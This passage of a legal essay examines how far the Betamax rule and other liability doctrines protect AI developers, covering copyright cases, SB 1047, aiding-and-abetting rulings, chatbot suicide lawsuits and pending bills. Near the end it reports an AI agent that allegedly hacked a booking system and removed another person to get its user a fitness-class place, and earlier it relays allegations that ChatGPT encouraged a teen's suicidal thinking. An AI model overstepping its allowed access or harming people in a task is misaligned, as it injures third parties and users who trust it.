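Even if the model is not a copy, an infringing output is. To decide who made that copy, American courts require volitional conduct, meaning that a direct infringer must have done something that counts as making the copy, not just owned the system that made it. The requirement comes from a 1995 California case against the internet provider Netcom, whose computers had automatically copied a user's infringing posts.

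The leading case on recording is Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings (2008). The cable company Cablevision planned a video recorder that stored recordings on the company's servers instead of in the customer's home. When a customer chose a program, the system copied it automatically. The Second Circuit held that the customer made the copy, because the customer is the person who "actually presses the button". Cablevision was therefore in roughly the same position as Sony, although it owned and ran the machines.

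Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", now relies on a similar idea. CNN sued it in May 2026, citing old advertisements in which Perplexity offered to save people the "extra steps and clicks" of reaching the news, according to Copyhype. Perplexity has asked a federal judge in New York to narrow the suit, arguing that it is not liable for automated responses to users' prompts (Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*). New York is in the Second Circuit, so the judge must follow *Cartoon Network* where it applies.

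But the reasoning in Cablevision may not apply to AI so neatly. Cablevision's customers got the particular programs they picked, whereas Perplexity's system determines what its answer to a user's question contains. In his dissent in ABC v. Aereo (2014), a case about streaming broadcast television, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a copy shop that lets customers run the machines doesn't make their copies, but a video-on-demand service is responsible for what it shows because it chooses the content. An AI company is somewhere between the two, because it chose the training data, or the sites its system searches, but not the request. The copy-shop comparison is more convincing when a user asks for a named work than when a vague prompt happens to produce one.

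Copyhype's *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026) argues that courts should abandon the button test. Under that test only one party can be the maker of a copy, which leaves out the company that designed the system and profits from it. This mattered less when copyright owners could rely on contributory liability instead. Scalia himself wrote that the requirement was meant to direct claims to the right category, "not to excuse defendants from accountability". Now that *Cox* has narrowed contributory liability, the paper proposes that courts ask who was a substantial cause of the copying, which could be more than one party. That would be a fair response to *Cox*, but it might also bring back, through direct liability, much of the liability the Supreme Court has just removed. Copyhype replies that internet providers would still be safe because they merely pass along whatever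 their users send.

### Control and profit

The other way to avoid the Betamax rule is to claim vicarious liability, which depends on control and financial benefit, not intent. The Ninth Circuit held in *Napster* that the rule does not apply to vicarious claims.

Control is easier to prove than financial benefit against a company that runs its own model. OpenAI's terms, for example, let it suspend users who break its rules, and a provider can filter both prompts and outputs. To decide whether there is a financial benefit, the Ninth Circuit asks whether the infringing material is a "draw" for customers. The draw need not be a large part of the business, but a copyright owner needs evidence that people subscribed, or stayed, because of it. Most people pay for a chatbot to do many things, which makes the subscription look like the flat fee that saved Cox from vicarious liability. An image service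 would face a greater risk of liability if its sign-ups jumped when it began to allow pictures of famous characters.

The writers suing NVIDIA have failed to establish a vicarious claim, at least for now, but their contributory claim over its download scripts survived. A vicarious claim is difficult to bring against the supplier of a toolkit because customers run the software themselves. The writers need facts showing both that NVIDIA could stop customers from misusing the software and that its income is tied to the infringement, not just to ordinary sales.

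### One picture of Darth Vader

Suppose a subscriber asks a hosted image service, one that runs on the provider's computers, for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident. (Someone did get such pictures from ChatGPT, set in the English town of Telford.)

The user may be a direct infringer. Copyright can protect a distinctive character, so a new picture of one can infringe even if no *Star Wars* film contains the scene. The user could argue fair use, and would have a better chance with a private joke than with a line of T-shirts. If the picture is fair use, the studio's contributory and vicarious claims over it fail too. One contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *AI and Copyright Law* would leave responsibility with the user, as the law does with photocopiers and word processors, and would expect users to check outputs before publishing them. That is reasonable for someone who typed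 "Darth Vader", but much harder for someone who gets a stranger's song lyrics without knowing it.

To hold the provider directly liable for the picture, the studio must satisfy the button test. The provider will say that the user asked for Vader by name. The studio will reply that the user typed two words and the model supplied the helmet and cape. A judge who followed *Cartoon Network* closely would probably side with the provider. Memorization doesn't help the studio much, because the picture is not a near-exact copy of any training image. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the picture as their example of output that isn't memorized.

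The contributory claim fails unless the provider encouraged such pictures, perhaps by advertising them, as MiniMax allegedly did. The vicarious claim is more promising because the provider can block the word "Vader". The parties would then argue over whether such pictures attract paying customers.

Now suppose the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the user runs the model at home. *Talkin Bout AI Generation* (2025), by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, treats this difference in how models reach people as one reason to analyze AI systems separately. The developer's computers no longer produce the picture, so there is no direct claim against it over the output. The developer also can't see or stop the user, which badly weakens the vicarious claim. The contributory claim still depends on encouragement. For the Vader picture, the developer is now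 in nearly the same position as Sony.

Memorization makes downloadable weights riskier in another way. If the same model has memorized actual stills from the film, every download of the weights may give someone a copy of those stills, and so may every repost by a third party. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't filter the model's outputs to keep the stills from the public, as a hosted provider can.

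### Which developers benefit, and what could replace the rule

The Betamax rule is most useful to a developer that releases a model and then has nothing more to do with its users. A company that stays involved can update its filters and ban repeat infringers, but those powers are evidence of control in a vicarious liability case, which gives developers a reason not to supervise users. But after *Cox*, a continuing relationship no longer matters much to contributory liability, and a company that hosts its model still has a good defense to vicarious liability, that it doesn't benefit financially from the infringement. The risk that a model has memorized copyrighted works is also a reason to stay involved.

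The effect is an incentive at the margin, not a free pass for anyone who publishes weights.

One alternative comes from product liability law. In 2007, the copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer proposed asking whether a safer design was feasible when the product came out, and whether the harm it would have prevented outweighed any loss of usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won. For AI, courts could extend the test beyond a model's design to how the company runs it, including whether it filters outputs, bans repeat infringers and has testers try to extract protected works before release. Congress could give companies that pass the test some protection from vicarious liability claims, so that staying involved with users would no longer count against them. The test would be difficult to apply because feasible safeguards change quickly and companies hold most of the evidence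 about them. A developer might also hesitate to invent a new safeguard if courts would then require it.

Bracha, also writing in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes a negligence standard under which a company would escape liability for infringing outputs if it had taken reasonable design precautions. He argues that making companies liable for every infringing output would lead them to block too much. Filters that stop infringement also stop lawful uses, and a company loses only its own profit from those uses, not their full value to the public. He also argues that a duty only to respond to notices would be too weak, because it would not cover the choices a company makes before anyone complains.

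This is a better account of the tradeoff than either extreme, but "reasonable" is the kind of standard that Breyer thought would leave inventors guessing. That uncertainty would be hardest on small developers. Courts also can't adopt negligence as a test for contributory infringement after *Cox*, because a careless company does not necessarily intend anyone to infringe. Congress would have to write the standard into the Copyright Act.

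## Whether the rule reaches harms other than copyright infringement

People can also use AI models to commit fraud, attack computers or plan violence. *Sony* is a copyright decision, so it does not bind courts in lawsuits over these harms. A developer can still ask for a similar rule, arguing that the maker of a model with many lawful uses should not be liable when a few people misuse it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who calls it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

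Only part of the reasoning in *Sony* supports extending the rule to harms other than copyright infringement. Stevens's worry about monopoly does not apply, because the victim of a cyberattack who sues for damages has no monopoly to extend. The argument about fault still applies, because selling a product with many lawful uses is poor evidence that the seller wants its customers to commit crimes. Breyer's fear of discouraging inventors also applies, but a court has to weigh it against injuries and deaths instead of lost license fees.

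### The debate over SB 1047

California lawmakers argued over this question in 2024, when they passed SB 1047 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. As the blogger thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047*, it would have required developers to write, publish and follow a reasonable plan for preventing "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers would also have stayed responsible for versions of their models that others fine-tuned, or trained further, for less than $10 million.

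Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, objected that lawmakers should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would punish the original developer for someone else's misuse, and that no developer can predict every use of a model. A participant in *My takes on SB 1047*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagined a model that students everywhere praise until one person uses it to help make a weapon and the model's developer becomes liable. Another participant replied that the bill would not apply if an ordinary person could have found the information without such a model.

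Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, pointed out that people could already sue AI developers under ordinary tort law. His bill was narrower in one respect, because only the attorney general could enforce its safety duties. In its final form, it also required only reasonable care, so a developer would not have been liable merely because a user did great damage. That answers much of Ng's and Li's criticism. Li's point about prediction is more persuasive for fine-tuned versions, since other people could change a model in ways its developer never tested.

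The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted developer liability among the bill's most controversial provisions and noted that later state bills departed from it. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to the California Senate. But it did not give developers immunity, so victims can still sue under the tort law that Wiener mentioned.

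### Aiding and abetting

The nearest general equivalent of contributory infringement is aiding and abetting, which Justice Sotomayor wanted to keep in copyright law. The Supreme Court has recently rejected two attempts to hold suppliers of widely used products and services liable for aiding and abetting.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of Nawras Alassaf sued Twitter, Facebook and Google after an Islamic State gunman killed him in an Istanbul nightclub. They sued under a federal statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack. They alleged that the Islamic State used the platforms to recruit and raise money, that the companies' algorithms recommended its posts to interested users, and that the companies knew this and removed too little.

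All nine justices ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas, who later wrote *Cox*, explained that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and the family had not connected the companies' help to the nightclub attack. Thomas observed that terrorists also use cell phones and email, but the providers are not normally accomplices.

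In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun makers supplied dealers they knew were selling to cartel traffickers, declined to police those dealers, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to cartel members. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with. She wrote that the lack of controls on dealers showed indifference at most. Many law-abiding customers bought the same guns, so the guns' appeal to cartel members did not make the makers participants in the cartels' crimes.

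Like *Sony*, both decisions refuse to treat a supplier as an accomplice merely because it knows that some customers will misuse an ordinary product. But neither made lawful uses a complete defense. In *Taamneh*, Thomas left room for claims against a company that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. He cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had mailed a doctor far more morphine than an honest practice could use. Morphine's lawful uses did not protect the company because of what it knew about this buyer.

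The same distinction could matter to an AI company. If its staff review an account, see that the user is running a fraud, and keep supplying the scripts, that knowledge could make the company an accomplice to the fraud, because aiding-and-abetting liability still applies outside copyright law. Under *Cox*, knowing that a user was copying songs would not make the company a contributory infringer. A developer that has only released its model's weights would rarely know that much about a user.

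### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the victim argues that the developer itself failed to take reasonable care, and in a product liability claim, that the product had a defect. Neither claim requires the victim to accuse the developer of being anyone's accomplice. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, would add to federal law a safer-design test for AI like the one Menell and Nimmer proposed for copyright. A claimant would also have to prove that the risk was foreseeable and that the product was not reasonably safe without the safer design.

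A product's lawful uses do not by themselves defeat a claim that it was negligently designed. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver said the steering column of his Chevrolet Corvair had made his injuries worse in a head-on crash. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design for collisions because nobody buys a car to crash it. The appeals court held that crashes are foreseeable, so the company had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. The car's usefulness for ordinary driving did not remove that duty.

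Under footnote 12 of *Grokster*, a failure to filter is not enough by itself to prove contributory infringement. In a design claim, that failure could be enough to establish liability if a workable filter would have prevented the injury. Such claims make *Smith & Wesson* less helpful to AI companies than it first appears. Because a 2005 federal law bars most other suits against gun makers over criminal misuse, Mexico argued that they were accomplices. AI developers have no comparable protection, so a plaintiff can argue directly that they were careless.

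In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI companion chatbots, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and released them to children without adequate safeguards. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as evidence that courts are beginning to apply product liability principles to AI.

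Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar suits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Conway's order is therefore an early ruling by one trial judge, and a settlement sets no precedent.

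The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company did not end the conversations. This allegation matters because it suggests that an inexpensive safeguard was available. OpenAI answered that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Misuse can be a defense to a product claim, but a weaker one than the Betamax rule, because a maker generally has to allow for foreseeable misuse.

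Other families have since sued OpenAI in the same court. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits as of December 1. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families who are still finding out whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

In the Garcia and Raine cases, the person who died was the user, so the plaintiffs did not have to explain why a company should be liable for someone else's crime. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, must explain this in the suit it filed against OpenAI in December 2025, which alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about her. A developer in this position can argue that it had no duty to control the user, or that the user's crime was the legal cause of the death. Courts are more likely to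 accept those arguments when the crime was hard to foresee. Fraud victims face a further obstacle because courts often reject negligence and product liability claims over purely financial losses.

Outside copyright, a model's usefulness may still protect its maker from strict liability, which applies even to a company that took every reasonable precaution. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Plaintiffs could still sue, but they would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

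### Laws that replace the test

Congress has already overridden the Betamax rule for one kind of copying tool. Section 1201 of title 17, which it enacted in 1998, bans the sale of tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its maker designed it primarily to break such locks;
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from breaking them;
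- its seller markets it for breaking them.

A tool can therefore have substantial lawful uses and still be illegal because of its design. The company 321 Studios sold software for copying DVDs, which carry encryption meant to prevent copying, and argued that its customers were making lawful backups of films they owned. In 2004, Judge Susan Illston, in California, held that the customers' lawful uses were no defense to the ban and ordered the company to stop selling the software. It closed within months. The statute also covers any "component, or part thereof", so Congress has already decided that a court may judge one part of such a tool separately. *Nazemian* raises the question of whether a court may do the same with AI toolkits.

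Several members of Congress want to write liability rules for AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would move toward the Betamax rule by protecting developers from some lawsuits if they disclose their training data and evaluation methods. Doctors and lawyers who use AI tools would remain liable to their patients and clients. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the nonprofit AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed the bill but warned that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret.

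The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A court applying such a clause would have no reason to ask whether the model also had lawful uses. But if "unintended" means that the user did not want the action either, the clause would not cover a fraud that the user requested. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the bill in November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

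### Harm that nobody asked for

That clause targets a problem that neither *Sony* nor *Taamneh* addresses. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating websites and accounts, can do harm that no person requested. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley imagined worse cases, such as an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room, and said the people who recklessly made such a product should be responsible (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

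Secondary liability requires a wrong by someone else. If the Australian only wanted a place in the class and had no reason to expect a hack, he may have done nothing wrong. In that case the developer cannot have aided a wrong by him, and there is no secondary liability for the Betamax rule to limit. The doctrine that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs has the same gap. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this doctrine applies only when the employee has committed a tort, and current law does not treat an AI agent as a person who can commit one.

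The victim therefore has to show that a person or company was at fault. The developer may have tested the agent poorly, or the user may have given it too much access. Hawley's proposed bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A victim might not need to know exactly what went wrong inside the model. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court could infer fault from the circumstances, as it might when a self-driving car runs a red light.

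Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified at the hearing that hacking laws may not fit these cases because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes the same for frontier developers, in addition to existing negligence and product liability claims. Under strict liability, a developer could be liable even if it took reasonable care and its user did nothing wrong.
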